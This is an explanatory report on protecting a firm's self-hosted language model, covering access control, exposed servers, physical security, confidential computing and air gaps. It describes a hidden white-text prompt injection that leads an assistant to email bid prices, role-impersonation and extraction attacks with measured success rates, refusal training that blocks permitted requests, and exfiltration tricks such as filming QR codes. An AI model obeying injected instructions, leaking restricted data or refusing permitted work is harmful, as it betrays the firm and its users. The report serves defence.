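One infected laptop gives an attacker a position inside the office network. Spreading from there to other machines used to take a skilled person many hours. Microsoft reports that in laboratory tests two AI models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no human help. The simulation had no defenders, so the tests show what an attacker could do on a network that nobody monitors.

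Segmentation also makes theft of the weights easier to spot. If 400 people each receive 50 answers of 4 KB a day, the server sends out 80 MB of text daily. Copying the 200 MB adapter would send as much data in one transfer as the server normally sends in two and a half days. A gateway that cuts off any response above, say, 1 MB would block such a transfer through the gateway, although a thief could still send the file slowly in small pieces.

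**Encrypting the stored weights** protects them if someone steals a disk or a backup. It does little against an intruder who controls the running server, because the server must decrypt the weights into memory to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk with processors that keep code and data encrypted in memory and let a remote party verify what they are running.

The benefit of encryption depends on who holds the key. If the key is in a file on the same disk as the data, a thief who takes the disk gets both. A better arrangement is a separate key server that releases the key when the inference server starts and records each release. The firm could then let one administrator run the inference server and another control the keys, so that neither can decrypt a backup alone. If an outside company holds the key, the firm is again relying on a third party, which it wanted to avoid by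 hosting the model itself.

**Rate limits** work better against bulk copying than against a search for one secret. If the gateway allows each account 200 prompts a day, imitating the model with a million prompts would take one account almost 14 years, though newer methods need far fewer. But an employee could make 300 tries in two days, which would very probably reveal a secret that appears in one answer in a hundred.

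**Logs** should therefore record enough to reveal such patterns, for example 300 nearly identical prompts from one account. That requires some record of the text. To limit the risk from this second copy of the text, the firm could keep full text for a few weeks, encrypted and readable only by investigators, and keep times, accounts and sizes for longer. The log machine should allow new entries but block changes to old ones, even by administrators of the inference server.

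### Servers that anyone can reach

All of this assumes that the server can be reached only through the gateway, but many are not set up that way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 machines in 130 countries that answered requests from the public internet and ran Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware.

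The count covers 293 days, and a scan on any single day would find far fewer machines. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the machines only once, while about 23,000 machines, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. The average was some 24,700 sightings a day, which is probably closer to what a one-day scan would find. The longer count may also include some machines more than once, because many were on home and telecom networks, where addresses often change. A much lower figure from a one-day scan need not contradict this one, since it would cover only the machines an attacker could reach that day and not every machine exposed at some point.

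According to SentinelLABS, Ollama by default listens only on 127.0.0.1, an address that other machines cannot reach. The most obvious change is to 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on all of the machine's network connections. An administrator who does this to give colleagues access also exposes the model to the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the traffic. The firm can avoid this by running the gateway on the same machine and keeping the default, or by setting Ollama to listen on one internal address.

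An open server gives strangers free computing power, but the risk is greater if the model is connected to other software or documents. Of the machines in the scan, 48% offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. Some also appeared to be set up for retrieval, which lets a model look things up in stored documents. An attacker can ask such a system to summarise the project roadmap or list the passwords in the documentation.

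The scan measured exposure, and it shows that running a model locally gives no protection by itself. It did not count break-ins or show how many of these machines held private data. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and many of the machines may well belong to hobbyists.

### What gets past this level

A hardware key protects the login, but the session token stays valid for hours afterwards. Malware on the engineer's laptop can copy the token, and the gateway will accept it from the thief. NIST's time limits reduce the damage, since a stolen token at AAL3 expires within 12 hours. A local server is safer here than a cloud service because the thief also has to be on the internal network. The firm loses that advantage if staff can connect from home with the same login and no check on the device.

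Some malware works without the token. Microsoft reports that malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants were installed nearly 900,000 times and collected users' chat histories. Such an extension could read the firm's prompts and answers on the engineer's screen after the engineer had passed every check.

Attackers can also get in through flaws in the server's own software, since a request that exploits one may never reach the login check. Microsoft says attackers first exploit a flaw within single-digit days of its disclosure, and warns that "a patch is also a disclosure" because it shows attackers what to look for. If the firm installs updates once a month, a new fix waits 15 days on average. An internal server is harder to reach than a public one, but its gateway, identity provider and inference software still need prompt updates.

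Prompt injection also bypasses the login. An authorised engineer may upload a client's document without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. In Microsoft's records of attacks on AI systems in its Azure cloud, malicious links made up 52% of the activity and abuse of identities and credentials only 10%, though the proportions at a private firm will differ.

The login does not stop authorised people from copying what they can access. An engineer can paste answers into a private email or photograph the screen. Permissions on what each person may retrieve limit how much one engineer can take. But an administrator of the inference server can copy the adapter, and the log will show a valid login with a hardware key.

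## Can one model serve people with different permissions?

A valid login shows that someone may use the model, but few organisations let every employee read every file. At the engineering firm, the bids team can see prices and the personnel office can see salaries, while a bridge designer can see neither. If the firm tunes one adapter on all these files, their contents are mixed in the same 100 million numbers, with no record of who may read what. The designer could then use extraction prompts to look for a colleague's salary. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) warns that an organisation's access rules "can completely break down" when people with different rights share such a model.

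Those rules usually follow one of two patterns. Under role-based control, a person's job determines what they may read, as in a clinic where nurses and accountants see different records. Under clearance-based control, files have levels of secrecy, and someone cleared for one level can also read everything below it. Both patterns divide the files into compartments, which are sets of files that require the same permission.

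Jayaraman and colleagues give an exact condition for correct access control. The system must produce every answer using only weights trained on compartments the user may read, plus weights that no compartment has affected, such as those of the public base model. With retrieval, the documents in the prompt must also come from compartments the user may read. No prompt can then extract text the user may not read, because that text had no influence on the answer. Other methods let the restricted text reach the model and try to keep it out of the answer, so they only make leaks rarer.

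| Method | Can restricted text reach the model? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to refuse | Yes | Leaks become rarer |
| Steering the model's activations | Yes | Leaks become rarer still |
| Retrieval filtered by the user's rights | No, if the labels are right and the weights hold nothing restricted | Separation by construction |
| One adapter per compartment | No, if the server loads the right adapters | Separation by construction |
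| Separate models on separate machines | No, if each user can reach only the right machines | Separation by construction, with the least shared software |

### Instructions to refuse

The cheapest method is to put the rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before each user's question. For the bridge designer, the software might add that this user may see drawings but not prices.

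*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well access rules in the system prompt prevent leaks, using a medical dataset of about 16,000 documents. The dataset has four roles, such as doctors and accountants, each with four permission levels. The model received a full record along with a question, and an answer counted as a leak if it disclosed anything above the user's level. Without rules, two small models leaked in 97% of cases. With the rules in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 9% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 42%. When users also told Llama to pretend they were administrators, its rate rose to 14%.

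The high rate without rules is consistent with *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), which describes models as often using all the information available to them, whatever the access rules. But even a model that always obeyed its instructions in tests would not provide access control. A database that denies a request does not send the data, however the user words the request, whereas a model's refusal is generated text and may change if the user words the request differently.

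In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested models on database questions with realistic access rules for each table and column. They note that models often blur the boundaries between roles. A firm with such a database should let the database enforce those rules, since it can do so exactly.

Training a model to refuse has the same weakness. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal training and output filters leave the underlying capability intact. Refusal training can also block legitimate work. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that wrote the answer or refusal were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at applying the rules than models that only classified requests, largely because they refused more permitted requests.

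### Steering the model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. They differ according to the permissions under which the model is answering, so software can detect when they drift from the pattern for the current user and push them back. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this without any training:

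1. Run sample questions under each department's permissions, record the activations in a few middle layers, and average them. Each department's average is its "anchor".
2. When a user asks a question, measure the distance between the new activations and the anchor for that user's department.
3. If the distance is small, let the model answer normally. If it is very large, refuse.
4. In between, shift the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others.

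If h is the current activation vector, c the user's anchor and c₁, c₂, … the anchors of departments the user may not access, the shift is

α(c − h) − β[(c₁ − h) + (c₂ − h) + …].

The researchers found that α = 0.6 gave the best balance. At that value, the first term moves the activations 60% of the way to the user's anchor. β is only 0.02. About 5% of legitimate questions exceed the lower threshold by design, so some honest users will get altered answers or refusals.

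The test set had 11,000 invented questions for five departments: personnel, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. Attack prompts, such as those in which users impersonated another role, succeeded about 90% of the time without rules, 29% with rules in the system prompt and 9% with steering. Answers took 10 to 25% longer with steering. The share of answers that met the user's needs within their permissions was about the same with steering as with system-prompt rules for two models, but fell from 81% to 75% for the third.

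A 9% success rate is still high if an employee is determined, since ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 61% of the time. Real prompts resemble one another, so the true chance over ten attempts is probably lower, but an employee can make far more than ten. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, and a patient user could collect small pieces of information over a long conversation.

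PERMIT uses the same idea but adds some training. It learns a small set of directions in which permissions change the activations, and adjusts the activations only along those. For Qwen, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the change. On the medical test, leaks fell to 0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. Llama's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing facts, fell slightly, from 0.85 without any rules to 0.83 with PERMIT. Qwen's rose from 0.77 to 0.80, probably because the method also trained it on the format of the correct answers.

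The rate rose from 0% to 1% when users posed as administrators. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend using the method in addition to existing access controls. Their recommendation seems right, because the whole medical record was still in the prompt. Steering suits cases where the user is allowed to see most of a document and the software cannot easily remove the rest.

### Filtering retrieval by the user's rights

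Retrieval lets ordinary software make the decision before the model receives anything. Jayaraman and colleagues define a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Administrators assign every document in the store to a compartment, ideally by copying the permissions it already has.
2. When a user logs in, the gateway looks up which compartments that user may read. It attaches this list to each query, and the user cannot change it.
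3. The search program looks only in those compartments.
4. The model receives the passages found and writes an answer.

If the bridge designer asks about salaries, the search finds nothing, so the model has no salary data to reveal. When someone's access rights change, the new rights apply from their next question, without retraining the model.

The definition assumes that the base model has not been tuned further, because filtering the document store removes nothing from the weights. With this method, the firm can safely tune the model only on material that all 400 employees may read.

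Jayaraman and colleagues did not measure this scheme. Its logic is sound, but it protects a file only if the file is labelled correctly. A salary spreadsheet saved in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years, but a search tool will find it in seconds. The firm should check the folders that the most people can open before connecting the store. It also has to label anything the system saves, because a stored answer based on a restricted file is as sensitive as the file.

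Retrieval may also not be enough for specialised material. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) argue that a model cannot accurately retrieve from a field it does not understand. Their example is a database whose layout is secret, so even its table names must stay hidden from some users. A model that writes queries for such a database may need tuning on it.

### One adapter per compartment

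The firm can tune on restricted files and still keep them apart by training a separate adapter on each compartment's files. Everyone shares the same public base model, and the server adds only the adapters that the user's rights allow. Ten adapters of 200 MB take up 2 GB, compared with 140 GB for the base model.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. The software compares a question with samples from each compartment, ranks the adapters by relevance, removes those the user may not use, and loads the most relevant of the rest. The researchers treated 21 websites as compartments and trained an adapter on each. They then gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better.

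| Base model (about 7 billion parameters) | User has access | User lacks access | Two best adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The first two columns of figures show that the adapters had learned about their own sites, and that removing the right one took away most of that knowledge. The guarantee comes from never having trained the remaining adapters on the restricted site, rather than from these figures, so it depends on the firm sorting its files correctly. If a client's confidential price appears in both the bids and accounts compartments, both adapters may reveal it.

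The last column shows that averaging two adapters, only one of which had seen the page being tested, made the result about as bad as having no access, or much worse. An employee who needs two compartments at once may therefore get poor answers about both.

An adapter can also determine how much detail an answer reveals. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train adapters for different policies, such as full disclosure or masking personal details, and a secret token in the request selects the adapter. At the firm, the gateway should add that token after checking the user's rights, because a user who held the token could pass it to another user.

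To check that the server loads the right adapters, Jayaraman and colleagues propose that an auditor log in as two users who share no compartments and send the same question from both accounts. The user with access to the relevant compartment should get clearly better answers. In their tests, an accuracy gap of more than 20 percentage points was enough to show that the control was working. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that the compartments contain similar material.

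### How many adapters, and do they combine?

With ten compartments, a person may or may not have access to each, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of rights, excluding the empty set. If the firm trained a full model for each set, it would store 143 TB of weights. Adapters reduce this to about 205 GB, but the firm would still train on every document 512 times as often as with ten single adapters, because each compartment belongs to 512 of the sets. An eleventh compartment would double the number of sets.

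The number of different sets of rights an organisation needs is usually far smaller. A firm with 400 employees cannot need more than 400 sets, and if it has 15 kinds of job it may need only 15. If it uses ten clearance levels that each include the ones below, there are only ten possible sets, so ten adapters are enough even without combining any.

Otherwise, the firm needs ten adapters that combine well, and the evidence is discouraging. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three schemes for a user with access to two compartments. "Activate" runs both adapters and averages their results, "Merge" combines their weights into one adapter, and "Union" trains a new adapter on both sets of data. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions in ten subjects and measured how much better it did with the permitted adapters than with forbidden ones. The difference was 59 percentage points for Union,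 20 for Activate and 18 for Merge. With more than two compartments, Activate's performance fell sharply and Merge's fell more gradually, while Union still performed well.

One explanation was that adapters interfere because they change the weights in overlapping directions. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PermDoRA* by comparing ordinary averaging with a method that averages the directions and sizes of the changes separately. Separate averaging made no real difference. With two subjects, Llama scored 0.53% under both methods, while Mistral scored 1.24% with ordinary averaging and 1.23% with separate averaging. The researchers suggest that the interference arises later, when the combined changes pass through the model's nonlinear layers. Scores this low make it hard for any method to show a benefit, so I would treat the result as a warning about merging,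 not a settled explanation of the interference.

*PermDoRA* also reports a score of 0.65 for how well an outsider can tell which compartment's adapter is loaded, where 0.5 is guessing, and treats this as a sign that adapters do not guarantee privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues, who devised the score, take a high value as evidence that the compartments are properly separated. Their reading fits access control better, because the score shows that an adapter has learned its own compartment's data, which its users are allowed to read anyway, and not that one compartment leaks into another.

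Other ways of combining adapters do better. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) selects adapters by the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question, then merges their responses, weighted by that similarity. Lazier et al. report that this matches or exceeds other mixing methods on two datasets. Alabdulkareem and colleagues run each adapter separately and take the highest score that any adapter gives to each possible next token. They tested this by having the model translate questions about three databases into database queries. The combined adapters' queries needed an average of 0.21 corrections per element, compared with 0.35 for a single adapter trained on all three databases.

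The combined adapters may still have answered few multi-database questions correctly, because one wrong element can spoil a query. Their output needed 0.2 to 0.4 corrections per element on those questions. The single adapter's output needed 0.4 to 1.0, and at most 1.7% of its answers were right. An adapter trained on every combination got at least 98% right. For now, a firm with a few common sets of rights should train one adapter for each.

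*DOMBA* (2025) trains only two models, on documents with different access levels, and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose one model was trained on a secret and gives the secret's next word a probability of 90%, while the other was not and gives it 0.1%. Their harmonic mean, one such average, is about 0.2%. This makes the secret very unlikely to appear, but the method fails if both models were trained on it.

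### Separate models on separate machines

Adapters on one server still share its memory, its logs and the program that selects between them. A bug in that program could load the wrong adapter, and an intruder who takes over the server gets every adapter. Running each adapter on a separate machine, with its own copy of the public base model, removes these shared parts. The network then lets users reach only the machines they have rights to.

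Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a "gold standard" for access control, but consider them too expensive for the largest models. Their alternative, GRAM, builds removable modules into a model during its original training. Models with several modules switched on performed well, so GRAM avoids the interference that occurs with adapters. However, the firm cannot add such modules to a model it has downloaded. The separation is approximate, because in the main experiment half of the training steps on restricted data also changed the shared part of the model.

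It makes sense for the firm to use separate machines for one or two compartments whose exposure would be disastrous, such as drawings for a defence client. People who need information from both machines then have to query each one and combine the answers themselves, unless the firm runs a third machine for them.

### Assistants with more rights than their users

All of this can fail if the model acts through its own account. Suppose the firm builds an assistant that searches files and sends email, and gives it access to all ten compartments so that it can help everyone. When the bridge designer asks for a colleague's salary, the document store checks the assistant's rights instead of the designer's and returns the file, so the designer gets it without having to attack the system.

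Prompt injection lets outsiders exploit the same mistake. Suppose a subcontractor sends the designer a PDF containing an instruction in white text for the assistant to find the firm's latest bid and email the price to an outside address. When the designer asks for a summary, the assistant also reads the hidden instruction, and its account has the rights to carry it out.

The remedy is to give the assistant only the rights of the person it is working for. The gateway passes the user's identity to the document store with each request, and the store checks that person's permissions. Even if the model fails to recognise the attack and follows the hidden instruction, a search for bid prices on the designer's behalf finds nothing.

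This does not help when a bids manager opens the same PDF, because the manager is allowed to read the prices. The firm therefore also has to restrict what the assistant can do in each task. The assistant needs no access to the file store or email while it summarises a document from outside. For other tasks, the software can require the user to approve any message that leaves the firm.

The asker's permissions can also be too broad when other people will read the answer. Alabdulkareem and colleagues give the example of someone with access to compartments A, B and C writing to a colleague who can access only A and B. The model should then use only the adapters for A and B. The same rule works for retrieval and group chats, where the software should use only the compartments that every recipient may read.

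## What does restricting physical access add?

At the physical-restriction level, the gateway accepts prompts only from a few machines in a secured room, so a thief with a stolen session token also has to get into that room. With access control alone, the thief could use the model from anywhere on the internal network. The inference server is also behind a locked door, so a passer-by can't pull out a disk.

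### From the street to the rack

Two sets of US rules describe most of the measures. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a family of physical controls (PE). ICD 705, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, covers how to build rooms for handling highly classified intelligence. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts both for companies that build the most advanced models. It assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, so the engineering firm can borrow from it selectively.

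| Measure | What it prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and badge readers | Strangers walking in | A borrowed badge, or someone who follows an employee through the door |
| Entry vestibule | Tailgating and badge lending | Anyone with a right to enter |
| Solid walls and ceiling, motion sensors | Unnoticed break-ins | A theft that is quicker than the guards |
| Escorts for visitors | A cleaner or technician alone with the equipment | An escort who doesn't know what to watch for |
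| Terminals without storage or open ports | Copying answers to a drive or a private account | A photograph of the screen |
| Ban on phones and drives | Photographs and recordings | A hidden phone, or a good memory |
| Locked racks | Staff in the room reaching the server's disks and ports | Whoever holds the rack key |
| Two people present | One person acting alone at an open rack | Two people working together |
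| Seals and inspections | A planted device staying in place for months | A theft completed between inspections |

An entry vestibule (control PE-3(8)) is a small space between two interlocking doors. The inner door opens only after the outer one has closed and the system has checked the person inside. An ordinary badge door, by contrast, stays open long enough for a second person to slip through. The SL5 draft also adds sensors that detect tailgating and a second authentication factor at the door, so that a borrowed badge is not enough to get in.

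Under ICD 705, the walls, floor and ceiling have to form one continuous barrier. In many offices the walls stop at the false ceiling, so an intruder can climb over them. The rules also require soundproofing against eavesdroppers and prohibit windows except where safety codes require them. When an alarm goes off, guards have 15 minutes to respond if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and five if they are not. A running server is closer to the second case, because it constantly holds decrypted model weights in memory.

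A USB drive can copy a 200 MB adapter in seconds, so even five minutes gives an intruder ample time to steal one. The SL5 draft therefore recommends several layers of security around the room, such as fences and controlled corridors, to detect intruders before they reach it. The firm can get some of the same protection by putting the room deep inside its building and locking the rack.

Visitors need an escort who is authorised to be there (PE-2(3)). The SL5 draft extends this to suppliers' staff and requires a log of everything they do. For repairs to the server, the escort should know enough about the hardware to notice a part the organisation did not order.

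Two-person rules come in two forms. One requires two authorised people to be in the room at all times. The other, which NIST calls dual authorisation, requires two people to approve a sensitive action, wherever they are. The firm could apply dual authorisation to any export of the adapter by splitting the decryption key so that no administrator can use it alone. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Four administrators can form six different pairs, so a dishonest one can't count on having the same partner each time.

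### Terminals, phones and drives

Most people who enter the room are authorised to be there, so the equipment inside matters at least as much as the lock on the door. A dedicated terminal has a screen and a keyboard but no disk. It loads its software over the network, runs only the model's chat page, and keeps nothing after shutdown. The firm blocks the USB ports and either provides no printer or installs one that prints the user's name on every page.

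The terminal should run only the programs on an approved list, a rule that NIST calls "deny-all, permit-by-exception". This blocks the malicious browser extensions that collect chat histories. Each terminal holds a private key that identifies it to the gateway, so an engineer who unplugs a terminal and connects a laptop to the same socket gets no access.

The firm needs to plan how people will log in, because a ban on phones rules out push approvals and app codes, and most hardware keys plug into the kind of port that the firm has blocked. A smart card avoids both problems if the reader is built into the computer. If the same card opens the door, the firm can also refuse logins from anyone who has not entered the room.

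A strict ban on phones is justified because each one is a camera, a microphone, a storage device and a radio. Lockers outside the door make the ban easy to follow, but somebody still has to check that people comply. The ban is quite inconvenient, especially for staff who expect calls from clients.

### Signals that leak from equipment

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves whenever the current in its cables and circuits changes. A screen redraws much the same picture at least 60 times a second, so an eavesdropper with a nearby antenna can average many repetitions to reduce the noise and may be able to reconstruct the text. Power lines can carry similar signals out of the room. The US government calls the countermeasures TEMPEST, and NIST covers them under emissions security (PE-19(1)).

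Shielding means enclosing the room or the rack in metal, which reflects and absorbs most of the radio waves. Every 10 decibels of shielding reduces the power of the escaping waves by a factor of ten, so a 60-decibel shield lets out one millionth of it. An unfiltered cable or a badly fitting door can undo much of this reduction. The SL5 draft therefore requires power conditioning as well as shielding, bans wireless devices from the room, and requires separate shielded racks for machines that hold the weights.

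An eavesdropper needs special equipment, a position close to the building and a lot of patience, and may get only what is on a screen at the time. A firm that does not expect a state agency to target it can reasonably skip the shielding and instead place its terminals well away from the outside walls, since the signals weaken with distance. Malware can also produce these signals deliberately, but this is mainly a concern for air-gapped systems.

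### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding worked at Google for three years before he took anything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google had guards, cameras at most entrances, badge readers, floors open only to certain staff, and escorts for guests. It required two-factor login, identified every device on its network and logged file transfers. It also compared badge records with login locations to detect anyone who logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

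Ding wrote software for Google's AI data centres, so he was authorised to read about them. From May 2022 he copied text from confidential files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This evaded the software that monitors the network for outgoing data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Within a year he had uploaded more than 500 files. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to make it look as though he was at work, when he was in China.

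Google noticed another upload that December and questioned him. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Google found those 19 months after the first upload, and only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 stolen pages on chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them, but does not list any model weights. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing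 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Punishments for such thefts vary widely. An engineer who stole missile-detection technology from a Californian company got 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

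At the physical-restriction level, locked-down terminals would probably have stopped Ding's method, because they have no notes app and cannot connect to a personal cloud account. To use them, Google would have had to move much of his team's daily work into secured rooms. Guards and badge readers did not stop him because he was allowed in. A stricter vestibule would have exposed the badge trick, but he used that only to hide his absence, not to take the files.

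He could also have tried photographing the pages with a hidden phone. At ten seconds each, 2,000 pages would take less than six hours, or little more than a minute per working day over a year. How well the terminals protect against a patient insider therefore depends on how well the phone ban is enforced.

### Checking and watching staff

The indictment describes the controls one AI company had in place. The SL5 draft indicates what the industry may adopt next. Its contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, although the draft says that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. It aims to make SL5 protection possible by 2028 or 2029, so it does not describe what those companies do today.

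The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels based on what they can access. People at the lowest level get baseline background checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, the company also interviews them and their references. People at the highest level face intensive monitoring and restrictions on later employment, and only they may enter the secured area without an escort. The draft leaves open whether any private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state agency's recruits, or whether governments will have to help.

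NIST also recommends an insider-threat programme that combines technical records with information from personnel files, because some insiders show signs of resentment or conflict at work before they act. Such a programme can intrude on employees' privacy, so NIST advises involving lawyers. In Ding's case, the most revealing fact was that he had never told Google about an outside company of his. A firm of 400 people may benefit more from requiring staff to declare outside work and occasionally searching company registers than from monitoring everyone more closely.

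### Confidential computing

A locked rack does little about the administrators who are allowed to open it, or who can log in to the server from elsewhere. Confidential computing is meant to stop them from reading the weights in the running server's memory. With a suitable processor and GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), it works roughly like this:

1. The processor starts the inference software in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives. An administrator who reads the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
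2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report as well. This step is called attestation.
3. The firm's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If everything matches, it releases the key to the weights.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Data passing between the processor and the GPUs stay encrypted on the way.

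If an administrator installs an altered version that saves the adapter to a file, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key. But attestation proves which code is running, "not that the code is correct", according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The protected software will still answer extraction prompts, and its flaws can expose the weights.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 GPUs lost 4 to 8% of their throughput, and less with larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a single rented H100, where throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second with one model (15%) and from 994 to 820 with a larger one (17%). The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the reduced throughput.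 The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

Software settings account for much of the difference in performance on newer chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports performance losses of 1 to 3% on well-configured machines and 30 to 40% with standard software. Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and producing a single token can require almost 200 commands. In a synthetic test, recording the whole sequence once and sending it as a single command cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

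With this and other fixes, a single GPU lost less than 1%. Their test of the patched software used a model with 72 billion parameters, close to the firm's 70 billion. Training on eight GPUs still ran 10 to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so the firm should run its own test and allow for a loss of 15 to 20% until then.

### Cheap attacks on the hardware

In 2025, two groups of researchers defeated these protections with cheap devices fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. According to KU Leuven, one attack, Battering RAM, used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from protected servers. It worked against both Intel's and AMD's technology.

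The other attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), used less than $1,000 of second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. They could then forge reports, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running a program with no protection. They also extracted secret keys from AMD's newest server chips. If a firm's key server accepted a forged report, it would release the key that decrypts the firm's model weights.

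Neither manufacturer plans to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can repair the memory encryption in existing processors. In a separate notice, Intel (2025) advises customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected.

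The makers are entitled to define what their chips protect against, but their definition undercuts a common reason for buying them. Customers often want confidential computing so that they don't have to trust a cloud provider. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that these customers distrust whoever operates the software but still trust whoever holds the hardware not to tamper with it, and that both are usually the same company.

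Confidential computing therefore still depends on restricting physical access. Both attacks require someone to install a device inside the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. The firm can photograph the inside of the server on delivery, close the case with numbered seals, and have two people present whenever anyone opens it. Its key server should also release keys only to processors on a list of the firm's own machines. Otherwise an attacker could buy a similar server, break its protection at home and use it to request the weights.

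However, restricting physical access is not always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

### What people can still carry out

Someone who reads an answer can memorise a bid price or a client's phone number in a few seconds, and no search at the door will find it. Longer passages need notes, which the firm can limit by providing numbered sheets and collecting them at the exit. But it can't stop people leaving with their expertise. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and someone with his experience could probably have done some of that without stealing any files.

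A photograph captures a whole screen of text, which for an ordinary user means a few answers at a time. An administrator who can run their own programs could copy the entire 200 MB adapter by displaying it as a series of QR codes and filming the screen with a phone. Each code holds just under 3 KB, so at ten codes a second this would take less than two hours. The firm should therefore apply the phone ban and the list of permitted programs to administrators' machines as well.

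The server also still needs network connections to the identity provider, the update system and the backup system, which are connected to the rest of the firm's network. An intruder in another country who takes over the backup system may be able to copy the adapter without entering the room.

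## How is a model deployed and kept current behind an air gap?

At the air-gapped level, the firm removes the last cables between the secured room and its office network, so a remote intruder has no connection to the server. Model files, security fixes and new design documents can no longer arrive over the network either, so people have to carry them in by hand and may bring in something harmful at the same time.

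### Carrying the model in

For the firm's first installation, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. List every file the system needs. Besides the weights, the server needs the tokeniser (which splits text into word fragments), software for inference, training and document search, drivers for the GPUs, and every package these depend on. To find what is missing, the firm can build a trial copy on a spare machine, unplug its network cable and see what fails.
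2. Read the licences. Sütfeld and Thore (2025), in *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, point out that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 models forbids their use in nuclear industries.
3. Download everything on a staging machine, a computer that has an internet connection but no link to the secured room. Record the source and version of each file.
4. Check the publisher's signatures and compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the published one.
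5. Scan the files for malware, and quarantine anything suspicious until a person has looked at it.
6. Copy the files to a new, numbered, encrypted drive, and have two people sign for it. At 500 MB a second, copying the 140 GB of weights takes about five minutes.
7. Check the hashes again on a separate import machine inside the room. The expected values should travel separately, for example on paper, because anyone who can alter the files on the drive can also alter a list stored beside them.
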